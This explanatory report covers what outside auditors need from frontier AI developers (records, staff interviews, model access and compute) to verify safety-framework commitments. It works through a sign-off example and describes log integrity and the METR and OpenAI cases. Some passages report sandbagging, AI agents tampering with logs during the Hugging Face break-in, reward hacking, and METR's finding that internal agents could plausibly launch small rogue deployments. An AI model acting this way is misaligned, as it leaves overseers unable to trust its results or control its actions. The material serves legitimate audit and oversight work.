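# Auditor access to internal records, staff, models and compute at AI developers

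## What a compliance audit has to establish, and the access it takes

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have published a safety framework, which is a set of commitments on testing their models for severe risks and on what the company will do once a model reaches a given danger threshold. The risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had a framework in May 2025.

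The companies write these frameworks themselves and carry them out in private. Customers, governments and rival developers cannot see whether a company does what it promised, and Homewood and colleagues point out that senior managers, board members and employees on other projects may not know either. In a compliance audit, an outside auditor checks whether the developer kept a stated commitment or met a legal duty. Homewood and colleagues call this a "review" when the company imposed the rules on itself, and keep "audit" for legal duties and more formal work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for both. The broader sense is more practical because much of the evidence, such as a dated approval or a test log, is the same for both kinds of rule.

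A company can comply fully with a framework that does too little to reduce risk. Checking whether the commitments would hold the risk down requires what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. Some commitments are also worded so loosely that no conduct could breach them. Anthropic, for instance, stated in a 2025 framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. Homewood and colleagues suggest writing commitments as conditionals, with a stated trigger and a stated response.

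### Audit and evaluation

An evaluator tests models or safeguards. In a typical capability evaluation, the evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in practice software, and reports how many it completes. An auditor has to establish whether the company ran the tests it had promised to run, on the model in question, and acted on the results. One body may do both jobs, and an auditor will often repeat an evaluation to check a reported score. But neither result implies the other. A company may skip every promised test of a model that turns out to be harmless, or follow its framework exactly and still release a model whose dangers the tests failed to detect.

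Brundage and colleagues illustrate the difference with sample findings for their "AI Assurance Levels", four grades of confidence that an audit can support. At the lowest grade, outside evaluators work for a few weeks through an interface, with a limited set of internal documents. The sample finding is that they saw no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. One grade up, the work takes months and includes governance records, staff interviews and some view of the model's internals. The auditors can then report that they reproduced the company's own tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

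Only the latter finding concerns compliance, and its strength depends on the grade of the audit. At the lowest grade, auditors largely trust the company's statements. At the next, they can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample, but they still assume that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them. At the top two grades, auditors would monitor the company continuously and also try to rule out deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this was not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest grade and $1 million or more at the next.

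Most of the existing guidance concerns the evaluator's job. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, covers outside checks on capability tests and safeguards and expressly leaves out AI auditing and regulatory compliance. As late as September 2026 there was no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

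### Records, staff, models and compute

An auditor may want access to records, staff, models and compute. Records are the company's documentation of its own work, such as test results, approval emails, incident reports, board minutes, usage logs and logs of how it used its own computing power. Access to staff means interviewing the people who ran the tests or made the decisions, and sometimes sitting in on their meetings. Access to models means being able to use and examine them, including unreleased versions. Compute is the processing power to run tests, and to rerun them when a result looks odd. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate dimension of access, because an evaluator with only three days can do little with even generous permissions.

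Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources by what they can show. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself. Process documents and approval emails show how it puts those intentions into practice, and interviews and message threads show what people do from day to day. Test results, system logs and the models themselves provide technical evidence. An auditor who sees only the charts and minutes could read many pages and still have little assurance that the company actually complies.

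Model access also comes in depths. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took over the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and introduced the term outside-the-box:

- **Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the numerical values inside the network as it processes an input).
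- **White-box access** is full access to activations, architecture and weights, the numbers that training has fixed.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers material around the model: source code, training data, documents, and the results of the developer's own tests.

An auditor can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, and vice versa. According to Casper and colleagues, white-box access allows stronger attacks on a model and study of its inner workings, but assessing the developer's methods or data requires outside-the-box access.

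Authors draw the boundaries between these kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data, is white-box for Casper and colleagues, largely grey-box for Charnock and colleagues, and outside-the-box for Brundage and colleagues. Readers therefore learn rather little from the phrase "grey-box access" in a report unless the report also lists what its authors could use.

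### One commitment, four claims

Suppose an invented developer's safety framework contains this sentence: "No model above our cyber threshold is used internally until safeguard S has been tested and a named officer has signed off." The cyber threshold is a level of skill at cyberattacks, which the company measures with a test score. Internal use means use by the company's own staff and automated agents, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Safeguard S might be a system that monitors the model's activity on the company's network and blocks anything that looks like an attack.

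*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. A developer that reports full compliance with the invented commitment is making four such claims.

*The developer tested the right model.* A developer has many models at any one time, including checkpoints (versions saved during training), research models and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can examine the best-behaved of these and miss a riskier one. Even a single checkpoint may behave differently once staff give it new tools or relax a filter. The auditor has to establish how the version and settings tested relate to those in use.

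*The score is correct.* The commitment applies only above the threshold, so a score wrongly below it removes the duty. A score may be too low because of too few attempts, a marking error, or sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it detects a test. The Frontier Model Forum considers repeat testing most useful for results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. It adds that a proper repeat may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, which is often hard to get.

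*The safeguard works.* Read literally, the commitment requires only a test, so a company could keep it even if S failed, as long as the officer signed. The sensible reading is that S has to pass, but the auditor and the company need to agree on that before the audit begins. One way to do so, which Homewood and colleagues describe, is to translate each commitment into an objective and a list of controls that an auditor can mark yes or no. For the invented commitment, one control might be that staff wrote down a pass mark for S before they ran the test, and another might be that the company's systems keep the model locked until the officer signs.

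To establish that the sign-off came before use, the auditor needs a reliable date for each. The date of first use is probably harder to determine, because use may begin when a single researcher tries out an early checkpoint. A backdated approval looks the same on paper as an honest one, which is a reason to compare it with system logs and with what the officer remembers.

| Claim | Access that bears on it | Why public querying does not settle it |
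|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the right model | Records (version identifiers in test and usage logs); models (the checkpoints themselves) | The public queries the released product, which may differ from the version staff used |
| The score is correct | Records (prompts, scoring rules, transcripts); models (the tested checkpoint, with fewer safeguards); compute (to repeat the test) | Refusals and usage limits can hide what the model is able to do |
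| The safeguard works | Models (with S on and off); compute (for many attempts); records (the developer's own results); staff (those who handle alerts) | S may cover internal use only, out of a public user's reach |
| The sign-off came before use | Records (the approval, the first entry in the usage log); staff (the officer, the first users) | A model's answers are no evidence of who approved it, or when |

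There is still a case for querying S. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* presents black-box access as the minimum for any AI audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. That is right for claims about behaviour, where paperwork cannot replace a direct test of S. But no level of model access, even to the full weights, helps verify the claim about sign-off, because it cannot show whether the officer signed on Monday or on Friday.

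### What outsiders have usually received

Outside evaluators have usually had, at best, a limited time with a model, through an interface, shortly before its release. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that the few with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025, had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. They have also had trouble confirming which version of a model they were testing, because developers sometimes updated it partway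 through and outsiders had few ways to notice.

Some testers have had much more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outsiders early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, direct access to the chain of thought, although by default the company provided models that were intended for the public or ready for production. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

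This kind of access improves measurement of the model and helps outsiders check whether a score is correct, but it reveals almost nothing about the company's conduct. When outsiders needed a fact from inside, they sometimes had to settle for an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that the fact is true. Charnock and colleagues record that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, obtained an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation has some value because it puts the company on record, but it still relies on the company's word.

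*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the same account of outside testing and objects that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives examples of what a test of the finished model leaves out, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. It also argues that such a test could not have caught the problems behind the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Both organisations favour embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR had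 begun to receive this kind of access.

The timing of access alone nearly determines whether an evaluator can check the hypothetical commitment. The commitment concerns the moment when a company starts using a model internally, which may be long before release. An evaluator who receives an interface a week before launch arrives after the developer has already kept or broken the commitment.

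## Internal records: decision logs, test results and incident files

An auditor who arrives after staff have begun to use a model has to reconstruct what happened, mostly from the company's own records. Homewood and colleagues classify sources as structural, procedural, operational or technical. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the same classes to internal audit, where the auditors report to the company's own board. It also covers what an audit can still conclude when it lacks one class of sources, which is useful to outside auditors too.

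| Class | Example documents | What it can prove | Sensitivity, as Gomez and colleagues rate it | What an audit can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed management statements | Who is formally responsible, and what the company intends | Low to medium | Only superficial findings on governance, from a poorly planned audit |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, approval emails, request tickets | That a process exists and has a sound design | Medium | What the policy intends, but not whether the controls suit it |
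| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, message threads, incident records | How people carry out the process | Medium to high | Whether a control has a sound design, but not whether it works |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, code, model weights | What the models and systems did | High | Nothing firm about the model, and little about the systems around it |

Internal materials are sensitive for different reasons. Leaked board minutes would mainly embarrass the company. A detailed description of a safeguard could help an attacker bypass it, and stolen model weights could cause catastrophic harm.

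Auditing standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, from limited assurance, a weaker conclusion for when the auditor did less work or saw less evidence. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors without technical information should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. Limited assurance can still be useful. For example, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could fine-tune its model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level of ability, and made recommendations from the documentation alone. Documentation was not enough in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, where operational audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

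The classes are less distinct than they appear in the table. Homewood and colleagues list system logs as technical in one place and mention logs as procedural in another. They also rate internal reports, including incident reports, as low in confidentiality, whereas Gomez and colleagues treat incident records as operational and fairly sensitive. Gomez and colleagues seem right, since an incident report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. An access agreement that covers "procedural information" could leave both sides unsure whether it includes the logs, so listing the records by name is safer.

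Fully checking the sign-off claim would require the most comprehensive review that Homewood and colleagues suggest, because only that version includes the system logs that would date the first use. The smallest version uses structural sources alone, which might identify the officer but not the date of the signature. A more ambitious version adds procedural sources and staff interviews, so the auditor could see the approval.

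### The records that matter most

A decision log records who approved or refused the use of a model, when, on what evidence and on what conditions. Many organisations keep no such log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes approvals and changes that are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, or missing. The tools engineers use to track training runs record settings and data versions but often omit who authorised a change and why. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological record that ties each approval or waiver to a model version and to the evaluation behind it, and have released software that does this. Their examples are a bank and a health system, but a frontier developer with many checkpoints has at least as much to track.

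Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors with access to the decision log look for cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision. A log that contains only approvals gives the auditor a reason to ask whether the framework has ever constrained a decision, though it does not prove a breach.

For test results, the auditor needs the full transcripts, which contain everything the model received and produced, and the elicitation logs, which record what the testers tried in order to bring out its full ability. A summary may give only a score, such as 12 of 40 cyber tasks solved. The auditor can learn only from the transcripts that the model refused ten of the others, or that a broken tool stopped it in five. The logs also need to cover every run, because a company that ran a test several times could report only the most favorable result. Brundage and colleagues expect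 auditors at their second grade of assurance to be able to detect such cherry-picking.

Unredacted reports from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or its safeguards, help an auditor judge whether safeguard S works. Gomez and colleagues propose that the auditor read the attacks and check that the company's fixes address the underlying weakness. A filter that blocks only the exact prompts in the report may fail if someone rewords them.

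Internal incident files matter partly because official reporting duties are narrow. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger this duty. An auditor who relied on mandatory reports could miss a serious event. The internal file should also let the auditor check whether the company updated its model, controls or policy afterwards.

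But an incident file may not be kept for long. In a hypothetical audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company had purged key conversation data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated the incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. An auditor would do well to ask about retention periods at the start and, where they are short, request a halt to deletion.

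Some developers also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. Each step of the argument should cite a document, so the auditor can use the case to decide what to request. Keeping the case current is a separate commitment, which a company could break within a few months of launch even if the original case was excellent. Homewood and colleagues give sample controls for maintaining it, such as two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release, all of which leave dated records.

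Board minutes are most useful without redactions. Gomez and colleagues propose checking them for deployments that went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissent, and a company might especially want to redact those passages. Minutes are often brief, however, so the lack of a recorded objection is weak evidence that nobody objected.

In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers of its models and argues that it can manage them. An auditor needs both the full text and the public version to judge whether the omitted passages would change the public version's conclusion. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic supplied further material through written answers, interviews and a checklist, and METR could then assess where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

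### Following the sign-off

The invented commitment requires a test of S and an officer's sign-off before internal use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how to make such a commitment checkable by an auditor. Before anyone examines the records, the parties agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao's example is a firm's claim that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends, but the method also applies here.

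The auditor and the company might agree to word the commitment this way: from January to June, under version 3 of the framework, nobody loaded a checkpoint above the threshold before S had passed its test and the officer had approved that checkpoint. The testing system would date the result for S, the approval system would date the sign-off, and the computing cluster would log each time a person or an agent loaded a model.

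Suppose S passed on 2 March, the officer approved the checkpoint at 14:10 on 4 March, and the first load in the cluster log is at 09:00 on 5 March. The events are in the right order, but the auditor must also confirm that the entries refer to the same checkpoint. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway logged a delivery four seconds after a person approved it, and the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint matched as well. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between the model that staff evaluated and the model in production.

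Real files are likely to be messier. The officer may have written "fine by me" in a chat on 3 March, and a researcher may have loaded the checkpoint that evening. One of Zhao's emails presents a similar difficulty. A user's account confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the permissions server had not issued a permission for it. The firm's policy required one, so this email contradicted the claim about all the emails, even though the user may well have meant to approve it. The auditor and the company should therefore decide in advance whether a chat message counts as a sign-off.

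Staff can hardly test S without running the model, so there will probably be a waiver that lets a small team run it early. The auditor then has to find out whether the framework permits waivers, who granted this one, and whether the team kept to its terms, for instance by using the checkpoint only in the test environment. If the framework doesn't allow waivers, the waiver is evidence of a breach, though perhaps a sensible one.

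Sometimes an auditor cannot tell whether an approval was given. In another of Zhao's cases, the firm lost an hour of its permission log while moving data to new storage. The record of an approval given in that hour may have been lost, so the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

If the approval log is complete, one reliable entry in the cluster log showing a load before approval is enough to contradict the claim that nothing was loaded early. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the cluster log captured every load.

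### Learning that a file is missing

Financial auditors test separately whether the events in the books took place (occurrence) and whether the books include every event (completeness). To test occurrence, they start from an entry and look for evidence that the event took place. To test completeness, they start from evidence outside the books, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) notes that the files a client supplies may omit essential information, so auditors have to work out what they need, request it and follow up.

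An auditor benefits from starting with a system-generated index rather than a list compiled by staff. If an auditor asks for "the relevant evaluations", staff may in good faith leave out a run that crashed or gave an odd result. An export from the evaluation system should include every run with its date, model version and status, so the auditor can ask why a particular run has no transcript. Consecutive run numbers also expose deletions, but they don't reveal events that nobody logged. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain.

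The auditor should choose files from the index, because a company that picks the sample can pick its tidiest cases. Random selection prevents this, but small samples often miss rare failures. Suppose 5 of 200 decisions to use a model lacked a sign-off. The chance that a random sample of 20 misses all five is (180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196), or about 59%. With a sample of 60, it falls to about 16%. No sample will include the five decisions if the company never entered them in the index.

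The auditor therefore needs to compare the index with a record that someone else keeps. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, which means tracking computing power closely enough to check that the company used it as described and did no large training run in secret. To check the sign-off claim, the auditor could look for an approval for every cluster job that loaded a large model, then look for the jobs that each approval covers.

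When records don't match, auditors still have to find out why. In one of Zhao's cases, the agent's log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Compute accounting is also technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance will have to take claims about compute largely on trust.

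Some gaps in the records exist because nothing was written down. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, and staff have another reason to do so if a court could compel disclosure of the documents. Auditors can use cross-checks to infer that a decision was made, but not to recover what people said about it.

If a company withholds a file, the auditor should at least have a record of the refusal. GovAI recommends that developers grant any request for further information unless they have a specific reason to deny it, and that they share the reason. At the highest grades of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditing standards do, and would send disputes to arbitration. Sometimes asking again is enough. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts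 on the Hugging Face break-in after METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, noted that the set they had was incomplete.

### Whether the log itself is reliable

A log is weak evidence if the people or systems it describes could have changed it. An engineer with administrator rights might change an awkward date. AI agents may also alter logs. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, says that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with them.

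Write-once storage is the simplest protection. It accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted for a fixed period. The auditor then mainly needs to find out who can switch it off.

Hashes make changes to a log detectable but do not prevent them. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so that hash *n* = H(entry *n*, hash *n* − 1), where H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If an engineer changes the date in entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. However, someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, and the new chain would pass the same check. To rule this out, another party has to hold a hash from the original chain where that person cannot alter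 it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that an append-only log run by the operator does not remove the need to trust the operator.

Even a perfect hash chain protects only the records entered into it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a recorder that anchors its log on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 software frameworks that both run AI agents and record what they do. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. When the researchers had one framework write false records in 28 runs, its hash chain verified every time.

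Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, left out some of the model's attempts to use tools in 19 of 28 ordinary runs with one company's model, and the records still looked orderly. When agent transcripts were altered, even the best reader noticed only about half of the changes. Comparing the transcripts with a separately kept ledger caught 64 of 66, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks in a test environment. A developer's approval log is simpler, but it has the same weakness if only the team that has to comply writes it.

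Whether a record keeper counts as separate depends on whom the auditor has reason to doubt. Zhao treats a server run by another team in the same firm as independent, which is reasonable if the auditor doubts only an agent or the team in charge of it. In a compliance audit, the auditor may have to doubt the whole company, which employs both teams. Evidence held outside the company would be stronger, such as a cloud provider's usage records or a hash that the company sends the auditor every day. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audit evidence by the weakest record on which the conclusion depends, with a low grade for unsigned logs from the provider.

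Few audits will meet that standard soon. At their second grade of assurance, Brundage and colleagues ask for samples of training and testing logs and for records of how the company allocated its compute. They don't require cryptographic evidence of where logs came from until the third grade, or tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure until the fourth.

The sign-off would be much easier to verify if the lock that holds the model back until the officer signs also logged the approval before letting anyone load the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests a similar design, in which every external action of an AI system goes through a checkpoint that records the action before carrying it out. The auditor would still have to make sure that nobody had another copy of the weights outside the lock.

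## Staff: interviews, questionnaires and the freedom to speak

An auditor who has matched the officer's approval to the cluster log knows when the officer signed, but not why. The officer may have read the full results for safeguard S, or signed because a launch was two days away and a colleague thought the results were fine. The approval email would look the same in both cases. Staff can also explain what a record means in practice, for example that everyone on a team treats a thumbs-up in chat as a sign-off, or that the written procedure describes a tool nobody has used since the spring.

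GovAI points out that the people who build and run safety systems may know about gaps and other details that nobody has written down. Sometimes they know well before an incident. On 29 October 2026, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times* and criticised OpenAI for leaving the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. An auditor who asked only for the monitoring policy would probably not have heard of the problem, but an interview with either employee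 might have revealed it before the break-in.

Interviews can also reveal judgements that staff have no reason to write down. GovAI suggests asking researchers whether current techniques for making models behave as intended will still work in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if they don't.

Staff statements are still weak evidence on their own, because people forget and have interests to protect. Under the standards for auditing US listed companies, an auditor can never conclude that a control works from asking staff alone. Interviews are most useful for showing the auditor which records to check. If a researcher remembers loading a checkpoint on the evening of 3 March, for example, the auditor can read the cluster log for that evening.

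### Five ways to learn from staff

GovAI lists five forms of access to staff. In the table, the last column applies each to the invented commitment.

| Method | What it can reveal | Costs and weaknesses | Use in checking the sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Reasons, unwritten practice, doubts; the auditor can follow up at once | Staff time; people may disclose unrelated secrets, or hold back | Ask the officer what they had read before signing |
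| Written questionnaire | Dated answers to the same questions from many people or companies | Slow to complete; lawyers can polish the answers | Ask each team to list every use of the model before 4 March |
| Demonstration | Whether a process runs as described, and how to design a better test of it | Preparation time; staff may show only a case that works | Ask an engineer to try to load an unapproved checkpoint |
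| Attendance at meetings | How people reach decisions, and whether they follow the written process | The auditor hears unrelated plans; the real discussion may move elsewhere | Sit in on the next approval meeting |
| Access to internal messaging | What people wrote at the time, before they expected an audit | Personal information and business strategy sit beside the relevant messages | Search for the checkpoint's name in the days before approval |

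Messages are probably the best of these sources for a question about past conduct, because staff can't rehearse what they have already written. They are also the most intrusive and the hardest to confine to the audit's subject. As a compromise, the auditor could choose the search terms and dates, and the company could list any results it withholds. Meetings show how the company makes decisions now, with an outsider in the room, but reveal little about past decisions.

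A demonstration is more convincing if the auditor picks the case. An engineer who loads an approved checkpoint shows only that the lock lets approved checkpoints load. The auditor learns more by asking the engineer to try loading an unapproved one, which the lock should block.

Sending questionnaires before holding interviews works well. Written answers commit the company to a version of events, and the auditor can then interview the people whose answers conflict with the logs. One round of questions is often not enough. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company agreed to further visits where they could clarify questions and address the limitations of earlier drafts.

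### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR gave a questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the four companies between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

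The work combined staff knowledge with model access. Each company answered METR's detailed questions about what its models could do and how it used and monitored them internally. Each also let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small edits in response to their comments.

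METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' attempts to stop them. METR also found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. An auditor who hopes to check compliance by matching approvals against a cluster log needs to know this early, because some companies' logs may be too incomplete. An Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the "main way we've defended against reward hacks", where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. A published framework might list several defences without showing which of them the staff rely on.

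METR could check companies' answers about their models' abilities against its own tests. It had a comparable direct check on monitoring only at Anthropic, where one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system in a separate exercise. This uncovered several vulnerabilities nobody had known about, some of which METR thought "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The questionnaire could hardly have revealed them, because the people filling it in didn't know about them.

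METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may well be right, but METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part besides the four named. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

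METR also says its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These concessions were reasonable in a voluntary study of risk across an industry, but they would defeat the purpose of a compliance audit, since a company that had broken its own framework could read the private findings and withdraw from the audit.

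### Who is in the room

GovAI suggests that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate an assessment, which saves everyone time. The company usually knows better than the auditor who did what, but a liaison who also picks the interviewees can steer the audit, even unintentionally, towards colleagues who are articulate and well disposed to the company.

The auditor can instead choose interviewees from the records. Suppose the cluster log shows that 30 people used the checkpoint, and three of them know of an early load that the log missed. If the auditor interviews five of the 30 at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the three is about 43%. With ten interviews, it rises to about 72%. If the company chooses the interviewees, the chance could be zero. People who have left the team or the company are worth including because they have less to fear from a manager, although they may have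 signed confidentiality agreements.

Managers should not sit in on interviews with people whose pay and promotion they decide. The case for excluding company lawyers is weaker, because a company has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from disclosing legal advice or unrelated trade secrets, and an employee may want guidance. However, the company's lawyer acts for the company. In American internal investigations, lawyers customarily tell the employee this at the start of the interview and explain that the company alone can decide whether to share the employee's statements with others. A sensible arrangement would be for the lawyer to tell staff beforehand which subjects are off limits and then wait outside. If the company insists that a lawyer attend, the auditor can at least record who was present at each interview.

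Even in private, staff may censor themselves, which Homewood and colleagues attribute to psychological concerns, organisational pressures and legal worries. A promise of anonymity gives limited protection, because a manager can guess who described the test of S if only three people ran it. Auditors may also face limits on publishing what staff tell them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

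Auditors can spot silence more easily than a rehearsed answer. Companies may legitimately prepare staff for an audit, and a nervous engineer may simply repeat the policy. Questions about a particular event are harder to prepare for than questions about the process in general. Staff can answer "How do you approve a model?" by reciting the policy, but they have to recall a specific occasion to answer "What did you have open on your screen when you approved this one?" It also helps to interview the officer and the engineers separately, on the same day. Small differences between their accounts are normal, while identical wording is a reason to look more closely. In either case, messages and logs are a better guide to what happened than agreement between witnesses.

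### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that involved contact with outside evaluators. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. Outside assessments depend on this kind of liaison.

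The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied sharing any. Wang wrote that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

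On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

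OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

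Later coverage focused on a different contact, not METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak or with ordinary caution, and they leave little evidence for either side. The House Democrats asked OpenAI in their October letter what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

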